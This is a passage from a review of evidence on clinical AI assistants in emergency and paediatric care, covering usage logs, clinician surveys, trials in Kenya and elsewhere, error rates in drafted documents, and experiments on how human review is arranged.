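Duke's logs of the assistant Scout are larger and separate users by profession. Scout answers questions about one patient's record and gives a citation for every claim. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so it is not a guideline assistant. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks. The 20% of users with the most tasks per active day accounted for 59% of all tasks. Senior physicians asked for a summary in about half of their tasks.

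The 148 nurses asked Scout to evaluate or work something out from the record in 43% of their tasks, compared with 15% across all users. Such tasks leave more room for error than looking up a result. Duke did not include nurses when it opened Scout to physicians and other practitioners in July 2026. These nurses had access through early trials, so they were probably more interested in the tool than most.

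Scout took a median of 40 seconds to respond, but one response in ten took more than two and a half minutes, half the interval between adrenaline doses in anaphylaxis.

Questions to literature assistants are more often about treatment. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined 620 questions that American physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, which receives more than a million questions a day. Questions about drugs and their toxicity were the largest group, followed by evaluation and management, and then diagnosis and prognosis. OpenEvidence helped to run the study, which sampled questions by specialty and so does not show what share of all its questions comes from emergency departments.

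*DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a much smaller study, found a similar order. Doctors and medical students kept a diary of how they used another assistant. They ticked treatment advice in 47 of 90 entries, medication details in 36 and emergency room use in 13, and could tick several categories per entry. The large paediatric test in Turin asked models only for diagnoses, so even a very good result there covers a minority of what clinicians seem to want from these tools.

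Clinicians seldom ask a follow-up question. In Brussels, conversations averaged 1.4 user messages. *MedArena* (2026), which collected clinicians' own questions and their preferences between models' answers, found that about 20% of conversations went beyond one exchange. If an assistant receives "Fever, 3 weeks old, LP?" and answers without asking for the baby's age in days, the doctor will probably not supply it later.

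### Surveys of doctors and trainees

Shy, Baloescu and colleagues emailed a survey to all members of the American College of Emergency Physicians (*Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). AlGoraini, Alsayyali and colleagues surveyed paediatric emergency physicians across Saudi Arabia (*Perceptions of large language models in medical education and clinical practice*, 2025). Miwa, Okamoto and colleagues added survey questions to a national examination for junior doctors in Japan (*Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine*, 2026). Aronoff and Mueller emailed a survey to residents in Buffalo, New York (*Resident resource use in clinical settings*, 2026).

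The table adds results for paediatricians in India (*Knowledge, attitudes and practices toward artificial intelligence among pediatricians in India*), British general practitioners (*General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*), and staff in intensive care and emergency departments (*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*).

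| Group | Replies | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency physicians, 2024–25 | 658 (1.8% of members) | 61% used some AI tool in clinical work |
| Saudi paediatric emergency physicians | 100 of an estimated 500 | 79% had ever used AI in practice or education |
| Japanese junior doctors, January 2025 | 2,989 of 9,179 (32.6%) | 39% used generative AI as a clinical search engine |
| Buffalo residents, June 2025 | 39 of about 445 (8.8%) | 59% often used OpenEvidence, 8% ChatGPT |
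| Indian paediatricians | 116 | 15% used any AI tool |
| British general practitioners, January 2025 | 1,005 (sample of fixed size) | 25% used generative AI in practice |
| Intensive care and emergency staff | 57 | 39% had used AI in practice |

The figures range from 15% to 79% partly because the surveys asked different questions. The Saudi survey counted physicians as users if they had tried ChatGPT once while studying, whereas the Buffalo survey counted only residents who used a tool daily or weekly. Doctors with strong views on AI may also be more likely to reply. The American survey had a response rate of 1.8%, so it shows that about 400 emergency physicians used AI at work but provides little evidence about the other members. The Japanese figure is the most reliable, although two-thirds of the examinees did not reply. Several of these surveys date from early 2025 or earlier, and use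 has probably grown since.

The Saudi physicians both trusted and doubted ChatGPT. AlGoraini and colleagues showed 100 physicians its advice on croup, a viral infection that narrows a child's airway. Of these, 85 agreed that the answer was highly valid, but 67 thought they could give a better one and 83 were worried about accuracy. Physicians with that much confidence in their own answers may reject good advice, though these physicians specialise in treating sick children and may often be right. General emergency physicians who seldom see newborns have less reason to be so confident.

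In Japan, 58% of respondents said they knew that automation bias could affect their judgement, but only 12% had received training in using generative AI as a search engine. Awareness was higher among users (68%) than non-users (52%). Knowing about the bias may not protect clinicians from it, given how much the planted errors misled the trained physicians in Pakistan.

Miwa and colleagues also found that 68% of users preferred to study a question themselves instead of asking a senior doctor, compared with 58% of non-users. Independent people may be more likely to use these tools, or the tools may be replacing some conversations with senior doctors. In the second case, departments lose a check, because a senior doctor who hears the question can notice that a "three-week-old" is 24 days old.

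### Tools from outside the hospital

Surveys are particularly useful for studying tools that hospitals do not provide, because hospital logs do not record their use. In the American survey, 31% of respondents used AI tools that were not integrated into their institution's systems. Of these, 63% used a chatbot or similar language tool, or about one in five of all respondents. This is the nearest available figure for unapproved use, but it may include some approved use, since a hospital may allow doctors to use a website that it has never connected to its records.

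Many employers seem to have taken no clear position. Among the British general practitioners, 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI in the previous year, but only 3% said their employer had prohibited it. Almost all (95%) had received no professional training in using it at work.

*OpenEvidence*, a product review, explains that verified health professionals in the United States and Canada can register for the tool individually and free of charge. Their questions can include details of a patient's case. Their hospital does not have to buy, test or install anything, and may not learn that its doctors rely on the tool. In Buffalo, 92% of the residents heard about new resources from other residents and 10% from librarians.

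A hospital's records of its own chatbot show only part of how its staff use assistants. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* draws on 30,503 conversations with a secure chatbot at Stanford's children's hospital. Most physicians there work for the university, which encourages them to use a different chatbot. The researchers also defined clinicians as people who diagnose, treat and prescribe, so they counted nurses as non-clinicians, along with administrators and computer staff. A paediatric hospital that wants to know what nurses ask about drug doses would need to separate nurses' conversations from those of other staff.

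### Opening the sources

Researchers could use logs to count how often clinicians open a citation. The Brussels assistant lists its sources as links that open inside the patient record, and selecting a citation in Scout opens the note or test result behind it. Griot and colleagues do not report how often anyone opened a link in the Brussels assistant, and the Duke results for Scout cover prompts, cost and repeat use but not how often citations were opened.

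Some clinicians do check an assistant's references. In *MedArena*, one clinician said they preferred a model because its rival seemed to have cited a reference that did not exist. However, comparing two answers gives clinicians a reason to check references, and they may not have that reason during a shift.

Click counts would also be an imperfect measure of checking. A doctor can open a guideline and miss the relevant footnote, just as many students in the prescribing experiment opened the right handbook entry and still followed a false alert. A doctor who opens nothing may already know the answer or may check it elsewhere. Of the 39 Buffalo residents, 23 often used OpenEvidence and 35 often used the reference work UpToDate, so at least 19 often used both. It is not known whether they used one to check the other or used them for different questions.

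The most useful log would link each of the assistant's answers to any source the clinician opened and the order that followed. A hospital could then see whether clinicians who opened the source were less likely to order a wrong dose. It would still need someone to judge which answers were wrong.

### A cohort of emergency interns

*AI-assisted vs. textbook-based vs. blended learning for acute abdomen diagnosis* (Wang and Fang, 2026) came closer to linking AI use with decisions, but its data do not link AI use to individual diagnoses. The study examined 720 diagnoses in cases of sudden or worsening abdominal pain, ten by each of 72 interns in a Chinese emergency department. At the end of the rotation, the interns reported whether they had relied mainly on textbooks, mainly on language models or on both.

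| Main resources | Correct diagnoses | Missed urgent conditions | Average earlier assessment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 73.0% | 13.7% | 68.2 |
| Language models | 82.4% | 14.3% | 73.7 |
| Both | 87.1% | 6.7% | 76.5 |

The interns who used language models made more correct diagnoses, but they also had higher assessment scores before the rotation. Wang and Fang therefore matched interns with similar backgrounds. Among the matched interns, those who combined language models with textbooks still did better than those who relied on textbooks (88.5% against 76.2%). The advantage of using mainly language models was smaller after matching (77.3% against 70.9%) and could be due to chance. Matching could not account for unmeasured differences such as diligence, and interns who consult both kinds of source may be more careful.

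Interns who relied mainly on language models missed urgent conditions about as often as those who used textbooks. They did better overall because they made fewer of the other kind of diagnostic error that Wang and Fang counted. That gain is less reassuring for an emergency department, because missing a perforated stomach matters more than most other errors.

The cohort can't show how often interns adopted correct advice or resisted wrong advice, because Wang and Fang did not record whether an intern had consulted a model about a particular patient, what the model had suggested or what the intern had thought beforehand. The database also mixed real patients with simulated ones, and the definition of AI use was inconsistent. Interns in the two AI groups were supposed to use AI at least weekly, but 13 of the 45 described their use as occasional.

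### Why incident reports cannot give an error rate

Hospitals ask staff to report errors, and safety bodies use such reports to issue warnings. A report can reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for. Dividing the number of reports by the number of answers does not give an error rate, however, because an error enters the count only if somebody notices it and takes the time to report it:

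reports = answers × share wrong × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

The number of errors clinicians report doesn't show how often an assistant is wrong, because it also depends on how many errors they notice. Suppose clinicians receive 10,000 answers, 4% are wrong, and they notice half of the errors and report a tenth of those they notice. The hospital would get 20 reports. It would get the same number if the error rate doubled to 8% but clinicians noticed only a quarter of the errors.

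Automation bias makes this problem worse because clinicians can only report the errors they notice. A nurse who trusts a suggested dose that is ten times too high, and injects it, may never connect the child's deterioration with the assistant. The errors that clinicians accept are therefore the least likely to be counted. As trust grows, reports may fall even if the assistant does not improve.

In the Brussels hospital's pilot, doctors voluntarily rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). After the hospital-wide launch, users left 190 ratings, on fewer than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot rate was higher because the doctors were volunteers who knew that researchers were interested in their opinions. A hospital that counted only complaints might have mistaken the drop in feedback for an improvement in the answers.

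The ratings were also an unreliable guide to errors. One doctor rated an answer positively but commented that it had not transcribed a surgical plan accurately. Another reported a hallucination because the assistant had written that palliative care was being considered. The notes did not mention this, but the doctor added that it was true.

The number of answers assistants give is often unknown too. A hospital can count conversations with its own assistant, but not the questions its doctors ask ChatGPT or OpenEvidence through their personal accounts, so two reports about a chatbot could come from 100 uses or 100,000.

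Individual reports are still useful because they can show that an error needs fixing, even without data on how often it occurs. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task in Scout found that the model sometimes misread doses described in sentences and added them up incorrectly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write up medicines could spot the mistake. Yeh and colleagues report that Duke changed the instructions so that Scout copied medication information word for word and did no dose calculations. No affected summary had reached a patient's record.

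A hospital can estimate the assistant's error rate by checking a random sample of answers, including those nobody complained about. Griot and colleagues suggest doing this routinely, perhaps with a second model to flag suspicious answers. The reviewers need the right expertise, or they will miss plausible errors like the summed doses. They also need enough answers about children, because a random sample from a general hospital may contain hardly any about newborns.

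## Trials and early deployments that involved patients

Few teams have compared patients whose clinicians use a language-model assistant with similar patients whose clinicians work without one, which is necessary to find out whether patients do better with the assistant. One trial took place in a children's emergency department, but its model drafted discharge documents and did not answer guideline questions. The trial is still useful here because researchers counted the errors that doctors caught and missed in the model's text about real children.

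### Discharge documents for 117 children

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial published in October 2026. Researchers took 153 children who were going home from one department and randomly assigned each to one of two groups. In one group, staff assembled the discharge document from standard templates. In the other, an open-weight language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, and a clinician checked and signed it. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with drafts from the model.

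The main outcome was how well the family's understanding at follow-up agreed with the record. The two groups differed by −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). If the score ran from 0 to 1, as these figures suggest, the drafts could have lowered understanding by up to 12% of the scale or raised it by up to 10%. Nearly a quarter of the randomised children were missing from the analysis, which adds to the uncertainty. A family that accurately repeated a mistake in the record might have scored well.

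Clinicians changed 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. The model had made 22 additions that the child's chart did not support, and clinicians removed 18 of them (82%), leaving four. It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and clinicians corrected only six (27%), leaving 16. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the expansions. Errors in the same draft are not independent, so the true ranges are somewhat wider, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

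### Why wrong expansions survive

A doctor can check a draft quickly against their memory of the visit, or more slowly against the notes, line by line. Checking from memory works well for catching false additions. For example, a doctor who treated a child will probably notice if the draft mentions a chest X-ray that the child never had.

When a model expands an abbreviation wrongly, it replaces something the doctor wrote. Suppose a doctor examines a child's chest and notes "NAD", meaning "no abnormality detected", and the model expands it to "no acute distress". Both phrases are reassuring and fit in a paragraph about breathing, so the doctor, who remembers a child with healthy lungs, reads on. But the next clinician to open the record learns only that the child looked comfortable, and can't tell that anyone listened to the chest. To catch the error, the doctor would have to go back to the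 shorthand.

The trial did not test this explanation. Clinicians may also have noticed some of the wrong expansions but left them because they made no practical difference. None of the discrepancies in the 117 final records was rated as seriously consequential.

The number of edited drafts is a poor measure of review, since 83% of drafts were edited, yet most of the wrong expansions remained. Many edits have little to do with accuracy. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined changes to notes that software had drafted from recorded consultations. Clinicians corrected names, doses and details of tests, but they also turned paragraphs into bullet points, moved surgical history under its own heading and cut repetition. After tidying a draft in these ways, a doctor may feel that they have checked it.

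Errors also remained after review in a study of hospital inpatients, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. Residents edited two summaries of each patient's stay, one by a language model and one by a physician, and made over 20% fewer edits to the model's. Senior physicians judged the edited versions equal in overall quality but found slightly more invented or distorted content in those drafted by the model. Most of it was minor, such as events in the wrong order.

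*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports a test of GPT-4 on 100 adult emergency visits. Of the summaries, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out relevant information, most often from the history or the physical examination. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, the section that sets out what should happen next. The average potential for harm was low, at 0.57 on a scale up to 7, but three errors scored 4 or more, which meant possible permanent harm. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones should do better.

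Careful review also uses up some of the time that drafting saves. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 eye doctors wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited a model's draft finished each discharge summary about a minute sooner than those who started from scratch, but the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower. The doctors who edited drafts took longer to write referrals than those who started from scratch.

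These results can't be applied directly to guideline assistants. Clinicians removed 82% of the unsupported additions from discharge drafts, but they had met the child and already knew most of what the document should contain. A doctor who asks a guideline assistant whether a 24-day-old needs a lumbar puncture is unsure of the answer, so an invented rule does not contradict anything they remember. Clinicians would probably catch a smaller share of unsupported sentences in guideline answers unless they opened the source.

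### A newborn assistant with compulsory review

AIFYA is closer to a guideline assistant for children. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it in public hospitals in Bungoma County, in rural western Kenya, from September 2024 to June 2025. Staff enter a baby's vital signs, gestational age and other observations on a tablet. A model based on GPT-4 and linked to Kenya's newborn and paediatric protocols then returns a checklist for assessment, diagnosis and treatment.

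Kuria and colleagues trained 50 health workers in a two-day workshop, and each had to score at least 80% in a test before using the tool. Their paper inconsistently gives the number of cases as 532 or 550 and the number of facilities as two, three or four. The table of patients lists 532 newborns at three hospitals, 452 of them at the county referral hospital. The newborns' average age was just over two days, and their average weight was 2.3 kg.

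The software builds in supervision by requiring the clinician to acknowledge, modify or reject each recommendation before going on, and it logs each choice. Every recommendation links to the exact page of the national protocol. The system also has dose calculators with range checks, and it displays warnings about danger signs. It can work offline, and staff needed it to do so in 35% of sessions.

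Two neonatologists rated the recommendations for 118 scenarios, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 88 (75%) correct, 18 (15%) partially correct, meaning safe but incomplete or less than ideal, and 12 (10%) incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. In a separate analysis of 40 difficult questions about doses and fluids, 30 answers were correct, six partially correct and four incorrect. Most of the discrepancies came from adjusting doses to the weight of extremely premature babies.

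It is not known how staff handled the 30 recommendations that were not fully correct at the bedside. The system logged whether staff accepted, changed or rejected each recommendation, but Kuria and colleagues did not examine this. The developers used the dosing errors to improve the dose calculations and safety limits. If a tenth of the recommendations for all 532 babies were incorrect, more than 50 newborns would have depended on somebody catching the error. This figure is rough because the researchers chose the scenarios to include complex cases rather than at random.

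The links would not have exposed every error. The reviewers judged the citations correct in 113 of the 118 scenarios. Even if all five faulty citations belonged to incorrect recommendations, at least seven incorrect recommendations had a correct citation. Kuria and colleagues explain that a recommendation can rest on an appropriate part of the protocol and still be wrong for the particular baby. Similarly, CORA's users abandoned their own correct answers much more often when a cited passage seemed to support the wrong one.

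A nurse used to good recommendations may also acknowledge the next one without reading it, and the log will look the same as if the nurse had read it. Staff seemed aware of this danger. Of the 33 who answered a survey, 17 named over-dependence on technology as their main concern about AI, and 10 named inaccurate recommendations.

The odds that staff followed a checklist of essential newborn care rose by 5% a month. The study had no comparison group, so the rise could equally be due to the training, the coaching or staff knowing that researchers were watching. The median time from triage to the first recorded decision was 23 minutes and did not change. AIFYA may therefore suit planned care on a newborn unit, but the study provides no evidence that it could help during a resuscitation.

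### AI Consult in Kenyan primary care

The largest body of evidence from patients comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, is built into the patient record and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its two versions differ in how they prompt the clinician.

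In the first version, the clinician pressed a button and chose one of four requests: a full review of the case, a short summary, a management plan or a rating of the notes. The software then sent the model everything recorded at that visit, without the patient's identity. It did not search a store of guidelines.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) tracked the uptake of this version from February to October 2024. Clinicians used it in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (22%), and the monthly share of visits rose from 4% to 47%. They chose the short summary in 61% of requests and the full review in 15%. They rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

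Interviews with staff showed that clinicians tended to open AI Consult for difficult or unclear cases but not for cases that looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse a tool they must choose to open. For example, a doctor who is sure that a feverish toddler has a cold would see no reason to consult it, even though a second opinion could reveal a missed illness.

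### The safety review and the under-fives

For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed visits from July to September 2024. Clinicians used AI Consult in 36,670 of the 78,366 consultations in that period (47%). The reviewers read 1,469 of the records, including those of 350 children under five. They compared the clinician's first notes, the model's answer and the final notes.

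| Finding | All ages (1,469) | Under five (350) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 (37%) | 138 (39%) |
| Hallucination in the model's answer | 50 (3%) | 10 (3%) |
| Actively harmful recommendation from the model | 115 (8%) | 24 (7%) |
| Harmful recommendation reflected in the final notes | 67 (5%) | 16 (5%) |
| Risk in the first notes reduced or removed | 118 (8%) | 27 (8%) |

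Among children under five, AI Consult helped reduce or remove a risk in 27 visits, and its harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 16. That is a small net gain if the risks were equally serious, which the review did not establish. Across all ages, the reviewers considered 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations a major safety concern and the other 78 a minor one. Inappropriate medicines were the most common problem, followed by failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

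Two-thirds of the harmful recommendations for under-fives were reflected in the final notes. This proportion may overstate how often clinicians followed wrong advice. If a recommendation was harmful because it omitted a diagnosis that the clinician had also missed, the final notes would match it even if the clinician had ignored it. The published counts do not separate such cases. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 24 harmful recommendations (95% confidence interval 47% to 82%).

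Agreement with guidelines did little to rule out harmful recommendations. The reviewers found that 1,455 of the 1,469 answers followed local guidelines fully or mostly, so at least 101 of the 115 answers with harmful recommendations did too. For the under-fives, at least 21 of 24 did. An answer can give the correct treatment for the diagnosis in the notes but miss a different diagnosis. In one case, a five-year-old had had a runny nose and snoring for a month, and the model concentrated on sinusitis without considering enlarged adenoids. The reviewers rated its reasoning as incomplete.

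Wrongly expanded abbreviations also appeared here and, together with misidentified drugs, accounted for 14 of the 50 hallucinations. The model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". It also treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although readings are naturally lower in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

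The model sometimes helped substantially. When one child came in with a cough and abdominal pain, it flagged long-standing faecal soiling, and the clinician re-examined the child, diagnosed the soiling and prescribed laxatives, a diet and a toilet routine. For a two-year-old with a cold, the model adjusted an antihistamine dose to suit the child's age. In 62% of visits, however, clinicians changed nothing in response to the model.

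The physicians assessed only the full case reviews, which made up less than 9% of requests by September 2024, so the error rates they found may not apply to the short summaries that most clinicians read. The positive ratings from clinicians are also weak evidence of safety. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to one rated answer in 200, whereas physicians who studied the full reviews found harmful advice in about one in 13.

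### The cluster-randomised trial

Penda then redesigned AI Consult so that it runs without the clinician requesting it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the new version as a safety net that looks for possible errors in the clinician's notes and decisions. In a joint study, Penda and OpenAI compared about 40,000 visits with and without the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16% lower with the tool and treatment errors 13% lower, according to Shroff (2025), in *Kenya’s AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters*. Fewer errors do not necessarily mean that more patients recover, and a later trial tested directly whether the tool improved recovery.

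In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. While an officer typed, the model checked the notes in the background and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones. Officers could follow or ignore the advice. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part.

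The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level or emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged each event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

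Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show a clear effect.

The raw rate of treatment failure is slightly higher with the tool, while the adjusted odds ratio favours it, because patients seen with and without the tool were split differently between the clinics. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw an officer without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure anyway, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

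Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from advice that officers may ignore, in a network that already audits its care, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

A panel reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. However, officers could copy the model's suggestions straight into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than in the care patients received. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and the diagnosis of malnutrition in children under five did not change.

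The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts gave neutral, unsafe or inappropriate advice, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice that the panel considered safe and appropriate. The main problem with red alerts therefore seems to have been that officers neglected good advice, as CORA's users did when they kept their own wrong answers. Automatic alerts reach clinicians who would not have pressed a button for advice, but do not ensure that they follow it.

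The results come from one private urban network whose clinicians seldom have a senior colleague to ask. Children's hospitals have more specialists, so a tool may have fewer mistakes to prevent there. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or emergency referral, the group most relevant to a resuscitation team. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing the study.

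### Triage software and other emergency tools

Decision support without a language model has been tested on a larger scale in emergency departments. Taylor and colleagues studied a triage tool that recommends an urgency level to the nurse and, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?*, is not a language model. The study covered 174,648 visits at three sites, nearly 19 times as many as in the Penda analysis. According to the vendor iatroX, the share of critical care patients whom nurses identified at triage rose from 78.8% to 83.1% after the tool was introduced. The median time from arrival to the first care area fell from 12 minutes to eight.

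With the tool, nurses missed about 17 of every 100 critical care patients instead of 21. In *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, Cheng (2026) rates the evidence as good, the second level on the publication's scale. But changes in staffing or patients can also affect a before-and-after comparison, and some of the gain could have come from more over-triage. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) evaluated the tool's economic effects in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, and several of them work for Danaher, which owns the tool.

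A triage tool is also easier to test than a guideline assistant. It assigns every patient one of a few urgency levels, and the hospital later learns who needed critical care. A guideline assistant answers different questions in free text, so someone has to read each answer to judge whether it is right. The triage results show that decision support can work in a busy department, but not that a guideline assistant will.

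Most research on emergency tools does not reach live use. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published between January 2015 and February 2025. They found 20 that had evaluated a tool, but only eight (40%) had done so live or prospectively, and another seven relied entirely on old records. Most of the tools were conventional prediction models, and Saleem and colleagues describe prospective emergency studies of generative models as scarce. Their search ended too early to include the SHAKED pilot or the discharge trial.

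They also found that successful adoption depended less on a tool's accuracy than on how well it fitted the patient record and the way staff worked. Penda changed both the timing and the content of AI Consult's advice, which is consistent with this finding.

### Deaths, missed illness and harm by age

No study described here was large enough to show whether a language-model assistant prevents or causes deaths. The Penda trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions. In the main analysis, 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have had any effect from cutting the odds of these events by 70% to nearly doubling them. Reviewers did not attribute any of the events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their abstract but warn in their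 discussion that the trial could not detect rare severe harms.

Six of the 9,691 patients died, a rate of about six per 10,000. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 150,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. It would need nearly 230,000 with the allowance that Agweyu and colleagues made for patients sharing a clinician. They decided against extending the trial after advisers estimated that detecting even modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

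*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* compared AI-supported triage with the Manchester Triage System in 18,000 adults at a very busy Turkish hospital, and reported 61% lower odds of death with AI-supported triage. The study provides no evidence about children. Such a large effect from sorting patients alone is also surprising, and other hospitals would need to replicate the result before anyone relied on it.

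Missed serious illness is harder to count than death, because someone has to discover the illness later. The Penda trial counted missed diagnoses as treatment failures, but its main result combined them with much milder events. A child who came back with the same cough and a child with missed meningitis each counted as one failure, so a tool could prevent several dangerous misses and hardly change the total.

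Such a total can obscure individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports that AI Consult prompted a clinician named Njeri to look again at an infant with a possible heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. A clinician whom the tool had falsely reassured might not notice the error, and so would not report it.

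The largest gap in the evidence for paediatric departments is how harm varies with age. The discharge trial enrolled only children but was small. The newborn study measured recommendations, adherence and speed, but did not compare survival. The safety review put all children under five in one group, so it gives no separate results for young infants.

The Penda trial included 2,156 children under five, of whom 491 were infants under one. It found no evidence that the effect of AI Consult varied with age. But at the overall failure rate, only about ten of those infants would have had a treatment failure, far too few to reveal a difference. A trial with the same mix of ages would need about 178,000 patients to include as many infants as this one had patients in total. Guidelines for fever change from week to week in the first month of life, and most of the infants in that larger trial would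 still be well past that age.

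## Ways of arranging human review, and how many errors each catches

None of the trials with patients compared different ways of arranging human review. The evidence on whether doctors should give their own answer before seeing the assistant's advice, or whether a second nurse should check every dose, comes mostly from experiments with vignettes, images and recordings. Few of these experiments counted the errors that reviewers caught, and most reported only an overall score.

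### Advice before or after the clinician's own answer

Software can show its advice straight away or wait until the clinician has committed to a view. Waiting should limit anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two approaches with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They reused the vignettes and scoring from the first GPT-4 trial, in which access to the model had raised scores by only two points.

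This time GPT-4 had long instructions for working alongside a doctor. In the first-opinion workflow, 27 physicians pasted in the vignette and read the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the second-opinion workflow, 43 physicians first answered using their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google. They then pasted in the vignette and their answer, read the model's response, and kept or revised their answer. Both groups could also see a table of agreements and disagreements with a critique of each diagnosis, and discuss the case with the model.

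| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% | – |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Both workflows improved on the usual resources, the first opinion by 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and the second opinion by 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6). The three-point difference between them could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions a doctor would act on, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

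The AI alone had a median score of 89.5%, which is probably the source of the 90% in the abstract. It comes from only 30 answers, and the AI's lead over the assisted physicians could be due to chance. Still, the trial provides no evidence that the physicians improved on the model's own answers.

The score for usual resources comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so some of that group's gain may come from looking at the case twice. After the second opinion, scores for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately introduce errors, so the 12 decreases do not measure how often wrong advice replaced a right answer.

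Answering first added 57 seconds per case, though this could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists took no longer when they had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings. Answering first therefore seems to add between nothing and a minute and a half to cases that take over ten minutes, and it should add less to a short question.

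Showing the AI's advice first has a clearer advantage under time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people in a hurry decided faster this way, with similar accuracy. The participants were not clinicians.

### Deference and failing systems

The best-known argument for making clinicians answer before seeing AI advice comes from a study led by Columbia University, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 skin conditions from photographs, with suggestions from an image-reading AI that was right about 79% of the time. Depending on the group, physicians saw the suggestion alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. Half the groups gave a diagnosis before seeing any of this and half afterwards,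 and everyone could then revise their answer.

Final accuracy did not differ clearly between the two orders. The researchers called physicians deferential if they got a case right only when the AI was right. With the language model's explanation, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first, the largest increase for any type of explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also suggests asking users for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's.

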